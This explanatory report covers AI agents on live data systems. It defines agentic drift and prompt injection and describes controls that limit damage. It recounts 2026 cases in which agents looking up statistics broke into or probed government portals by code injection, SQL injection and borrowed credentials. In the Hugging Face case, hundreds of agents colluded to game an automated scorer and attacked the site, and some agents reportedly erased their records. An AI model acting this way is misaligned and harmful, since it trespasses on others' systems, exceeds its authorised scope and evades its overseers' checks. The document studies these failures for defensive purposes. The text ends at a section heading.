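# AI agents on live data systems: drift beyond the task, prompt injection, and the controls that limit damage

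## How an agent works on live data, and two ways it can leave its task

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. People use agents to look up statistics, compare prices, fill in forms and pay for things, often on systems that other people depend on, such as a health ministry's spending database or a hotel's reservation book. Like a chatbot, an agent can give a wrong answer, but it can also do something that nobody with the authority to approve it had allowed. Sometimes the model takes a step outside its task without an attacker's involvement, which is called agentic drift. In other cases, the model follows new instructions in text it reads during the task, which is called prompt injection. The difference matters to people who run agents or the data services that agents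 visit because some defences work against only one of these problems, while others, more usefully, work against both.

### The loop, the keys and the live system

In two invented examples, a health economist asks a research agent for one country's public spending on a certain medicine in a single year, and a traveller asks a booking agent for a hotel room under 200 a night.

The research agent's model starts with a text containing the economist's request, standing instructions from the company that runs the agent, and a list of tools. It replies with a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as a web search, in a format that ordinary software can parse. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model reads the updated text and requests the next action, perhaps opening the ministry's reporting page, then querying that page for the medicine and the year.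 This continues until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call. The booking agent runs the same loop, except that its last call makes a payment.

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an agent as a model that plans and an execution loop that connects it to outside functions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds memory and external data sources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists tools that include a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. The model can act on the outside world only through software that can refuse a call, so a control placed in that software works whatever the model outputs.

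Many services require credentials before they respond. An agent usually supplies a secret key or a token, a string of characters that shows whose account the request belongs to. The check identifies the account but not the purpose of the request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a firm's procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments under its identity, and the audit logs look legitimate. A key can also work for someone who was never meant to have it. Outlook India reports that OpenAI agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and that one case involved Census Bureau data fetched with developer credentials that had been left online.

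A live production system is the one that real users depend on, unlike a copy or test environment, which engineers can break and reset without affecting those users. If the research agent sends thousands of heavy queries to a live service, it may slow the page for everyone else. If it makes a live booking, it takes a room off the market and charges a card. These effects are real even if the operator considers the run an exercise. Outlook India reports that the contacts with the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission took place while OpenAI was training and evaluating its models, but the websites were live.

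### Who decides what the agent may do

Scope means the actions and data allowed for a task by the person or body entitled to decide. It is hard to settle on someone else's live system because at least three parties are entitled to decide. The user sets the task and, in the traveller's case, the budget. The operator, the company or person that configures and runs the agent, chooses its tools and accounts and may forbid things the user would allow. The owner of the data service decides what visitors may do on its machines, through terms of use, logins, request limits and refusals.

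AI developers have thought hard about how to rank the user and the operator. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which states how the company's models should behave, sets out a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists the parties in that chain as OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order as platform, developer, user, then guidelines, with untrusted data ignored by default.

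The owner of a website that the agent visits has no place in that order. This is right for commands, since text on a web page should not direct the economist's agent, but it leaves a gap for permissions. A staff-only notice reaches the model through the same channel as a stranger's malicious instructions, and a model that ignored both would resist the attack but also trespass. The sensible reading is that the owner can restrict what the agent does on the owner's own system but can never add to its task.

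If so, none of the three permissions overrides the others. Each party decides about what belongs to it, and an action is in scope only if all three allow it. For example, an economist who writes "get me the figure, whatever it takes" does not give anyone more rights on the ministry's server.

Even when data are public, how an agent reaches them matters. The Census figures were public, but the agent reached them in a way the bureau had not meant to offer. The owner's terms can also come into play before an agent receives any data, as in a smaller case involving CDC WONDER, a service of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that answers custom requests for health statistics. ICT&health's *AI-agenten hacken zorgsystemen om gegevens te vinden*, a Dutch article on findings by the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce, reports that an automated program accepted the data-use terms while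 trying to submit a request there, which makes it hard to say who had agreed to them.

### Drift

Agentic drift is an agent's departure from its scope through its own choice of steps, with no attacker involved. Defining that scope takes some care because a good agent is supposed to choose its own steps. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable account by separating an agent's objective from its individual actions. An agent that starts rewriting password rules for the whole organisation while investigating one user's failed login has changed its objective without anyone's approval. An agent that spends a weekly grocery budget on groceries and an expensive blender still has the right objective, but one of its actions does not serve it. The same is true of a coding agent that deletes the production database while trying to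 free up storage space, as it was asked to do.

Siu and colleagues use "task drift" only for a changed objective and call a single excessive action "capability misuse". The distinction matters little to the owner of the deleted database, and the term "agentic drift" covers both. They consider an agent that is fixing an authentication bug to be refining its task if it also updates a related security library, but to have left the task if it starts tuning unrelated database queries.

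*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the idea as a function, *H*, that takes the record of the agent's steps so far and the original objective. It returns 1 if the steps still serve the objective and 0 if they do not. Task drift occurs when *H* returns 0 and no authenticated party has approved the change. This definition leaves open the hard part, which is how to judge whether the steps serve the objective. Checking the steps against the objective is also not enough by itself, since *H* would return 1 for a research agent that broke into a server to fetch the figure the economist wanted.

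There is no agreed way to compute such a function. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers have no criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives. It describes the candidate measures as early and not standardised.

Drift can be counted when the agent's limits are written down as explicit constraints. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an agent that selected and contacted people on behalf of a small business, under rules about who was eligible. The experimenters put it under sustained pressure over several messages. In all fifteen runs, the agent issued at least one query that dropped an authorised constraint, and the widened lists included up to 213 ineligible people. It went on to contact someone out of scope in only two runs. Counting only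 finished actions would therefore give a drift rate of 13 per cent, compared with 100 per cent from the query log.

Doubling the pressure from three messages to six raised the number of such runs from two to four. Leaving the purpose of the task vague had a much larger effect. With the same model, data and pressure, the agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. These are small samples from one kind of task, but the order of events probably carries over to other work, since an agent generally has to find data before it can misuse them.

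### What else goes by the name

The phrase "agentic drift" is already in print, mostly with meanings other than an agent leaving its task. *Agentic drift*, an article by Mirza for IBM, uses it for behaviour that changes as the underlying model is updated, the training data shift or the business context changes. An agent that once answered well may then answer worse, and the remedy is to rerun a fixed set of tests. Leaving scope requires no such change and can happen on an agent's first day. Mirza's own example involves both meanings, with a network-planning agent that learns after an update to skip a required check because the answer then comes faster.

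Other writers use "drift" to mean a slow change in the authority the agent holds. NHIMG's *Agentic Scope Drift*, an entry in an industry glossary, describes access that grows after approval through new integrations and reused tokens. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) discusses permissions that outlast the conditions under which the user granted them. Its example is the claim that Apple's Siri, which had permission to respond to its wake phrase, also recorded other conversations. Apple paid $95 million to settle the claim without admitting liability. Summarising an agent's history can have a similar effect. Mint's *How to handle an AI agent that outgrows its mandate*, an opinion piece, cites tests over 1,323 episodes in which agents broke no constraints while the model had the full text of those constraints, but broke them in 30 per cent of cases after condensing their histories into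 summaries. NHIMG's *AI Agent Drift*, another entry in the same glossary, comes closest to defining drift as an agent's own departure from its scope. It describes an agent that diverges from its authorised plan without being compromised or malicious. A glossary is weak authority for a definition, but no stronger source seems to have established one.

Goal drift is the problem most easily confused with leaving scope, because the experiments on it look so relevant. Researchers give an agent an explicit goal, expose it to competing objectives over a long run, and measure how well it keeps to the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds many agents vulnerable to this kind of pressure from their context, and traces some of the trouble to instructions that don't state every constraint. The finding about instructions fits the experiment with the vague purpose. But an agent can pass a goal-drift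 test and still leave its scope. According to ICT&health, the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 was looking for government spending on medicines. It kept to that goal but used methods that were out of bounds. If anything, keeping to the goal more firmly would make this sort of departure worse.

### Prompt injection and code injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a database record. Indirect injection is the main kind to plan for on live data. It gets in because the agent's loop adds every tool result to the same running text as the user's request, and the model has no dependable way to mark part of that text as data only.

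Looking for suspicious wording helps less than one would expect. Siu and colleagues examined all 45 injection tasks in two standard test suites, AgentDojo and WASP, and for each task one author could construct an ordinary situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same thing. A request to change the recipient of a recurring payment, for example, is routine from the account holder but an attack when it comes from a web page. The result depends on one author's judgment of what is plausible, but the examples are convincing, and they show that the problem lies in who gave the instruction. Security engineers have known this pattern since the 1980s as the confused deputy, in which a program with real authority carries out a request for somebody who has none.

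Code injection targets a server, whereas prompt injection targets the model. In code injection, someone, possibly the agent itself, sends input that the server runs as a command or a query. The best-known form is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. If a careless website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into its query, a visitor who types the right fragment can change what the database returns.

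Code injection is a technique that an agent may use either because an attacker's prompt led it to or because it drifted beyond its task. Unit 42 built a mock investment assistant and showed that an attacker's prompt could lead it to exploit a SQL injection flaw in its own database tool and reveal the contents of a table. Webtekno's *OpenAI Ajanları Dur Durak Bilmiyor*, a Turkish news report, describes OpenAI agents that tried SQL injection on a university's digital library and a public data platform without any attacker asking them to, because they could not otherwise get the figures they were looking for.

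### The two agents, each off course twice

The table gives an example of each kind of departure for the research agent and the booking agent. The examples, including the prices, are invented. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else refused.

| Agent and departure | Cause | First sign | Control that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent, by drift | The ministry's page refuses the query, and the model looks for another way into the server | A new route to the same data straight after a refusal | Software that ends the task, or calls a person, when a service refuses access |
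| Research agent, by injection | A page in the search results contains text telling the agent to send its notes elsewhere | A request to an address that the task has no use for | An allowlist of destinations |
| Booking agent, by drift | No room under 200 is left, and the model settles for one at 240 | A search with the price limit removed | A spending cap in the payment software, outside the model's reach |
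| Booking agent, by injection | A hotel listing contains text telling the agent to pay a "deposit" to another account | A payee who is not the hotel | A person who approves payee and amount before any money moves |

The signs in the two drift rows have some support outside the examples. In The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*, Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, argues that monitoring should look for "persistence past a refusal", whereas most monitoring now looks for large spikes in activity. The missing price limit in the hotel example corresponds to the dropped constraint seen in the query log in all fifteen runs.

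None of the four controls depends on knowing why the agent went wrong. The spending cap would also stop an injected instruction to book the most expensive suite, and the allowlist would also block a research agent that drifted to another server. Once the call has been stopped, the cause matters because it affects what the operator needs to examine. The operator can look for the source of drift in its own instructions and tools, but injected text comes from someone else and remains on the page, where the next agent to read it may have no allowlist.

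## Cases in which agents looking up public figures tried to break in

In June 2026, OpenAI asked one of its agents to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The agent ended up running commands on a server belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking into a government website. OpenAI and outside researchers have since found many more cases in which agents took unusual steps to get ordinary statistics. Most are much milder than the Australian case, and some are hard to attribute to anyone.

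### The Medicare statistics portal

The agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that researchers use to look up totals. According to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website*, the site's contents include billing and immunisation figures, organ donor register information and annual reports, none of which directly identifies a patient. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, describes the site as a dated legacy system.

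Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI ran the agent on an internal test model that lacked the safety measures of its public products. OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the access happened during internal training and evaluation, and that its models had no authorisation for it. So the question was an exercise, and probably nobody outside OpenAI was waiting for the answer.

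Information Age reconstructed the order of events from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a national body that publishes health data, although the question called only for published statistics. That attempt failed. At around 4 to 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. It began with routine requests for statistics and broke in when those did not give it what it needed.

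In September, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia to say that the model had found a way to "make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface". The model needed no private account or password. This type of attack is called code injection. Services Australia's security staff confirmed the flaw five days later with the help of penetration testers, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points.

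Through this opening the model read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back, which did nothing to help it find a spending figure. Security testers write such files to learn whether they can change a machine as well as read from it, and the model probably had the same purpose. If so, it was by then exploring what it could do on the server, which went beyond looking up medicines.

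OpenAI's team found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records or personal information, deleted anything or set up a way to return. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the agency's network, and his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. These assurances are only partly independent. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated OpenAI's findings almost item by item while the agency's staff were still checking them against their own logs.

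Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the Australian breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He may well be right, but that is little comfort to other agencies with old portals, because many other AI agents could manage an unsophisticated break-in.

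### Where the accounts differ

Time zones explain one of the disagreements between published accounts. The Straits Times and several other outlets date the intrusion to 18 June, while the parliamentary documents date it to 19 June. It happened at 4 a.m. on the 19th in eastern Australia, which was 11 a.m. on the 18th in San Francisco, so both dates are correct.

It is also fairly clear that the agent wrote to the server. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) reported that the agent had written files to an internal server and that nobody had made their contents public. Albanese, too, spoke of a technology that "has written material". OpenAI's press statement at the time mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but its email to Services Australia had described the test file two weeks earlier, so its account did not conflict with Albanese's.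 It remains uncertain how many files there were and whether they stayed on the server. The email refers to one small file, while Stanciuc writes that the agent left files behind.

The accounts of whether the agent took login credentials are harder to reconcile. In its September email, OpenAI reported no sign that the model had accessed credentials. Stanciuc, reporting the company's fuller account of 28 September, writes that the agent took both internal files and login credentials. The later account is probably more accurate, because it followed more investigation and a company has little reason to overstate what its model took. It is also more worrying, because anyone with working credentials can get back in after the owner has fixed the original flaw, so the owner has to replace them.

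The accounts also differ on what happened just before the break-in. Marles said that the portal had refused the agent certain information and that the agent then "scaled the fence". Albanese also described blocks that clearly denied the agent access. In Stanciuc's version, the agent broke in because it could not find the figures. Software that ends a task as soon as a service refuses access would have stopped the agent in the politicians' version, but it might have done nothing if the portal had only returned an empty result. The portal may have both refused access and returned empty results.

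### Four agencies, then five

The number of Australian government sites involved grew as OpenAI disclosed more. When Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion, he named three other bodies whose websites the agents might have contacted. Marles said those contacts looked "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. Four days later OpenAI said its models had accessed all four agencies without permission, and the details Stanciuc gives seem inconsistent with Marles's description.

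At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (BOCSAR), a model found login credentials embedded in a public crime map and used them to retrieve system settings and logs. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed key and used it to download survey totals. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), agents tried to bypass access controls, although the data they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI reported that its models had taken no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four.

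About a week after the Medicare announcement, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving the Fire History service of the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, which carries an ABC News report, quotes the company as saying that a model's queries "went beyond its intended use" and collected summary fire statistics that the service did not offer to the public. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* instead reports that a model researching wildfire statistics used crafted queries to infer metadata, meaning information about how the database is organised. Both accounts could be true, because knowing how a database is organised makes it easier to query it for unpublished totals. OpenAI had found no personal information in the results it had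 reviewed.

That makes five services, or two break-ins if one follows the ABC report and counts only Medicare and Fire History. The count depends on whether using a key that someone left exposed is a break-in, and the key's owner would probably say it is.

### What agents left in other people's records

Unlike OpenAI, which can search its own logs, outsiders have had to work from traces on public websites. Two investigations by Transluce rely on services that agents used to reach pages indirectly. One is urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address in its own remote browser and reports what it finds. An agent that cannot reach a page directly can get its contents this way, and the public reports show what it was looking for. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, collected some 30,000 scans between November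 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

The scans show agents trying to exploit three data providers after ordinary retrieval had failed:

- On 25 and 26 May they tried the University of New Mexico's digital library, with methods that included SQL injection and path traversal, in which a visitor asks a server for files outside the folder it is meant to share.
- On 28 May they tried Data USA, a free platform that pools American government data.
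- On 20 and 21 June they tried AIHW's collections of interactive charts.

None of the tasks involved security. The researchers saw only a few probes at each site and no sign that any had worked.

An earlier case in the same records illustrates how agents can get to that point. On 6 March an agent, apparently looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics, requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into plain text, and finally used the scanner with a small program it had written. It did not hack the Thai source, but after each failure it turned to a less ordinary method. From mid-April, thousands of requests in the urlquery.net records used the same final technique.

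The evidence linking this traffic to OpenAI is indirect. Reuters reported in early September that thousands of agents were using an abandoned German wiki as a message board, where they traded answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, then had his own agent search for the same traces elsewhere and found more sites within hours. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and AIHW to that group of agents because the targets, tactics and timing match. They do not claim a direct link for the New Mexico library.

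The timing seems the strongest of the three grounds. The urlquery.net traffic that used the elaborate technique collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki, which would be a strange coincidence if different companies had been running the two. Shared targets are weaker evidence, because if the agents were working through a published set of test questions, another laboratory's agents would visit the same obscure statistics pages.

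Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, identifies the group as the one that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Transluce instead links it to the agents on the wiki, whose activity there ended on 22 June, more than two weeks before the Hugging Face attack began. Nolan may have merged the two groups because both came from OpenAI. Nolan also reports that the latest traces, from mid-September, seem to include failed attempts to hack into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade on it. If so, some of this traffic had a purpose other than looking up statistics.

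The researchers acknowledge that their records omit private scans and anything the agents did by other routes, so successful exploits may be missing. For example, their three cases do not include the Medicare portal intrusion, the only one in which an agent certainly ran commands on a government server. The records are probably good evidence that attempts happened but poor evidence of how many succeeded. The researchers are less confident in the traces from November 2025 than in those from March onwards, because the November requests were simpler and could have come from other agents. According to Kwon, OpenAI's own review of its agents' testing also goes back to November 2025.

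The sources also differ on when agents tried AIHW. In the parliamentary documents, an agent tried AIHW before it turned to Medicare. The attempts Transluce found were on 20 and 21 June, more than a day after the Medicare intrusion, which is too long a gap for time zones to explain. The likeliest explanation is that there were at least two visits. OpenAI was running many agents at once, and Transluce could see only those that went through urlquery.net. The agent that tried AIHW before Medicare may have gone to AIHW directly.

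### The US Department of Education and a published test question

In a follow-up a week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages on request. Agents had used the archive in much the same way as the scanner. On 17 June alone, the agents sent more than 200,000 requests, an average of more than two a second, to the US Department of Education's Civil Rights Data Collection, which publishes figures on American schools.

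One of those requests was a basic SQL injection probe aimed at the site's normal filter, but it failed. In the 40 seconds before it, the agents sent nine requests with unusual values in the field that identifies a state. Some look like harmless attempts to fetch two states at once, and others more like tests of how the site handles bad input. Cable and colleagues say they cannot tell what the requests were for without access to the agents' reasoning. If the same agent sent all ten requests, it went from odd queries to an attempted attack within 40 seconds, which would leave a human supervisor almost no time to step in.

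This case is unusually informative because the researchers found the question the agents were working on. It comes from DeepSearchQA, a set of test questions Google published to measure how well agents search the web. The question asks which of four states (South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia or Virginia) had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment in the 2017–2018 school year. The agents' queries used the codes for that school year, for race-based bullying and for those four states. In principle, the answer takes eight numbers, two for each state.

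The match is good evidence of what the agents were doing, and it supports the researchers' view that somebody was grading them on finding niche facts. It does not show whose agents they were, because anyone can download the test. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI, and 99.6 per cent of the tagged requests used the combination of codes that fits the question. Anyone could type those letters, but another laboratory's agents would have little apparent reason to. OpenAI was still investigating the incident when Outlook India reported on it, and the department said that its reviews had found no impact on its website or databases.

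The evidence from Canada is weaker. On 28 May and 9 June the archive recorded 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, all related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen carried attack payloads, which apparently failed. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI, although the methods resemble those in the cases they do attribute to it.

Besides the two failed hacks, the researchers describe a larger body of aggressive but less serious activity. Agents used sites in unintended ways, sometimes against explicit usage policies, at the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the CDC, the SEC and agencies in five states. The researchers did not find agents reaching non-public information in any of these records.

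### Borrowed keys and a count of 55 websites

OpenAI has disclosed two cases of its own in the United States, both involving public information. On two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, its models reached public data in a way the company had not expected. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials, no access to accounts or non-public data, and no changes to the commission's systems. The Census Bureau case is somewhat more serious because the agents used someone else's developer credentials.

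Something similar happened with the FBI's crime statistics. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and that this put their FBI queries and one user's access key in a usage log that anyone could read. According to a remark Fortune quotes, almost anyone could have acquired such a key, and some holders guarded theirs badly. The key therefore protected no secrets, but it did tie requests to a person who would have had to answer for any trouble they caused.

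The largest count comes from Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up. It identified 55 websites from which OpenAI agents had taken data between March and 20 September, including those of the FBI's crime data service, the CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Most of the data was public, but Asymmetric Security also reports that agents looked for exposed configuration files, opened accounts with disposable email addresses, and got into staging environments, which are near-copies of a site where engineers test changes before release.

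The figure of 55 counts websites that agents took data from, not break-ins, and for many of them the only irregularity may have been how the agents got the data. Asymmetric began its investigation only days before publishing, used only public records and gave little detail on how it reached its conclusions, and no outside expert had confirmed them when Smalley wrote. Asymmetric also reports that the agents erased records of what they had done, so public information alone could not show whether they had reached anything sensitive. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity consisted of routine research tasks on publicly available information. That is compatible with Asymmetric's findings, since an agent can use irregular methods for a routine research task.

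### Sorting the cases by seriousness

The table is ordered from the mildest kind of access to the most serious. It omits the remaining sites in Asymmetric's count because there is too little detail to tell them apart.

| Case | Kind of access | What the agents obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Unusual access to public data | Public information on two websites | OpenAI, as reported by Outlook India |
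| Census Bureau | Someone else's credential | Public data | OpenAI, as reported by Outlook India |
| FBI crime statistics | Someone else's credential | Not known in detail | Fortune |
| Victorian Department of Health | Someone else's credential | Survey totals and configuration information | OpenAI, as reported by TechRadar |
| BOCSAR crime map | Someone else's credential | System settings and logs | OpenAI, as reported by Stanciuc |
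| Library and Archives Canada | Failed exploit, not firmly attributed | Nothing non-public found | Cable and colleagues |
| University of New Mexico | Failed exploit, not firmly attributed | No sign of success | Cable and colleagues |
| Data USA | Failed exploit | No sign of success | Cable and colleagues |
| US Department of Education | Failed exploit | Nothing non-public found | Cable and colleagues |
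| AIHW | Failed exploit | Apparently only public data | OpenAI, as reported by Stanciuc; Cable and colleagues |
| NSW Fire History service | Successful exploit, of a mild kind | Unpublished summary statistics | OpenAI, as reported by The Pulse of NH |
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | Successful exploit | Internal files and settings; the agent also wrote a file | OpenAI's email, as reported by Information Age |

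This order ranks the cases by method. Ranking them by loss would give a different order, because BOCSAR lost system settings and logs to an agent that only logged in, while the Department of Education lost nothing to an agent that attempted an attack. The order also doesn't reflect load. More than 200,000 requests in a day could badly slow a small service even if every request were proper.

For someone who runs an agent, whether an exploit succeeds matters less than it appears to. The result of the probe at the Department of Education depended on how its engineers had built the site, and the agent would presumably have sent the same text to a weaker one. An operator who finds a failed attempt in the logs has the same problem to fix as OpenAI had after Medicare, though less to apologize for.

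The Fire History case is the hardest to classify. The service answered every query it received, and OpenAI describes the case only as use beyond what the owner intended. The case belongs among the successful exploits because the agent crafted its queries to extract information that the service did not offer, but classifying it as unusual access would also be reasonable.

### Whether anyone put the agents up to it

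These cases all look like drift. No account of them mentions an outsider who planted instructions for the agents to find. Asked whether a foreign state might have been behind the Medicare intrusion, Albanese said there was "no suggestion of foreign actors" and described a research project that had strayed where it should not have. Kwon called the breaches accidental. OpenAI's failure to mention an attacker is also some evidence of drift, since planted text would have shifted some of the blame away from the company.

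The evidence against prompt injection is stronger for some cases than for others. OpenAI has records of what its agents read before they acted, and has reviewed them for the Australian sites and the two American ones it disclosed. Transluce and Asymmetric had only the requests that the agents sent, and a request to the New Mexico library looks the same whether the model came up with it alone or took the idea from a page. In the cases that only outside researchers have examined, prompt injection was probably absent, but this is inferred from the pattern of requests, in which stranger methods followed failed attempts at ordinary retrieval.

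One complication is that the agents were reading each other's messages. Besides the German wiki, Fortune describes text-sharing sites where they exchanged more than 100 messages, some to coordinate on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa, and a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where they made close to 30 edits. According to Outlook India, OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found agents adopting goals from one another. An answer left on a wiki is only information, but if a post told other agents to try a certain route into a server and they did, it would fit the definition of prompt injection even though no human attacker wrote it. No account of the Medicare intrusion mentions such a post.

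## Why an agent goes on after it is refused, and how often

Most of what outsiders know about the statistics cases comes from requests, which show what an agent did but not why. The reasons are easier to see in a July 2026 test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, because OpenAI let outside investigators read what the agents had written to themselves as they worked. Several teams have also run experiments that put a goal and a rule in conflict. The evidence suggests that agents fail to notice a limit less often than one would expect. They go on mostly because permitted means will not finish the task, and because their instructions, and probably their training, push them to finish it.

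### What the agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must hack into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the specified flaw cannot give access, which the benchmark's developers had not intended.

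The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. Within hours they worked out how to compute the flags without hacking anything. They did not simply submit these flags, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. They looked for ways to fool the scorer and broke into Hugging Face hoping to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so any of them could have passed with a computed flag.

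About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". This does not fit well with the idea that agents go beyond their task because they don't know its limits.

The share of agents that took part in the attack depends heavily on which agents one counts. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest reading of "tens of thousands", then 3.5 per cent attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent joined. An agent's chance of leaving its scope seems to have depended mostly on what it came across, which an average over all the agents does not capture.

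Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the transcript reading for the investigators. About 5 per cent of the attackers had run on the same model, and the rest on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and did not intend to release. The investigators warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may make that agent's reasoning look better than it was. This bias would tend to hide admissions of wrongdoing, so the admissions that the model did report are fairly good evidence.

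### Training that rewards the answer

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the final figure, an agent that used somebody else's key to get it scores as well as one that found it on the ministry's page, and an agent that honestly reports that the figure is unavailable scores nothing.

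In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at a question it can't answer from the ministry's page. In 95 it reports this and scores zero. In the other five it finds a way around the page and gets full marks. Training then strengthens whatever the model did in those five attempts, even though nobody meant to teach it to get around refusals.

Cable and colleagues assembled a timeline from public scanning records that fits this account. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the agents moved from what may have been simple look-ups to attempted break-ins. Cable and colleagues write that this change is "consistent with, but does not prove," learning over one or more training runs.

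That caution seems right, because other explanations fit the same dates. OpenAI may have switched to a more capable model or set harder questions, and the November traces may come from different agents. The agents were also trading tips on message boards, so a technique could spread among them without any training. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards, which gives the training account some support.

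OpenAI could test the idea by giving successive versions of a model the same blocked question and checking whether later ones try to get around the block more often. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour goes back to particular reinforcement learning runs. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this, since the agreed scope of their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the persistent model. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed requests from strangers.

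### A refusal that looks like a fault

When a web server turns down a request, it normally returns a code. One code means the visitor may not have the page, another that the page does not exist, and a third that the service is temporarily unavailable. Retrying makes sense only for the third. Old or badly built services often return the wrong code or an empty result, so the agent has to guess what happened.

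When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, the agents interpreted the failures differently. One received a "service unavailable" code, assumed the site was overloaded, and decided to wait. Another realized that its credential was no longer valid and posted on the message board that this route no longer worked. A third, which had lost access to some other infrastructure, assumed its token had expired and considered making a new one. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase the agents and do not count how common each reaction was.

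Misreading a refusal can explain why an agent repeats a request, but it doesn't explain a break-in well. An agent that believes a server is overloaded has no reason to try running commands on it. More often, the agent may understand the refusal and treat it as a technical problem. Earlier in the attack, Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots, and a number of them began troubleshooting.

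### Limits that nobody stated, and limits in the wrong place

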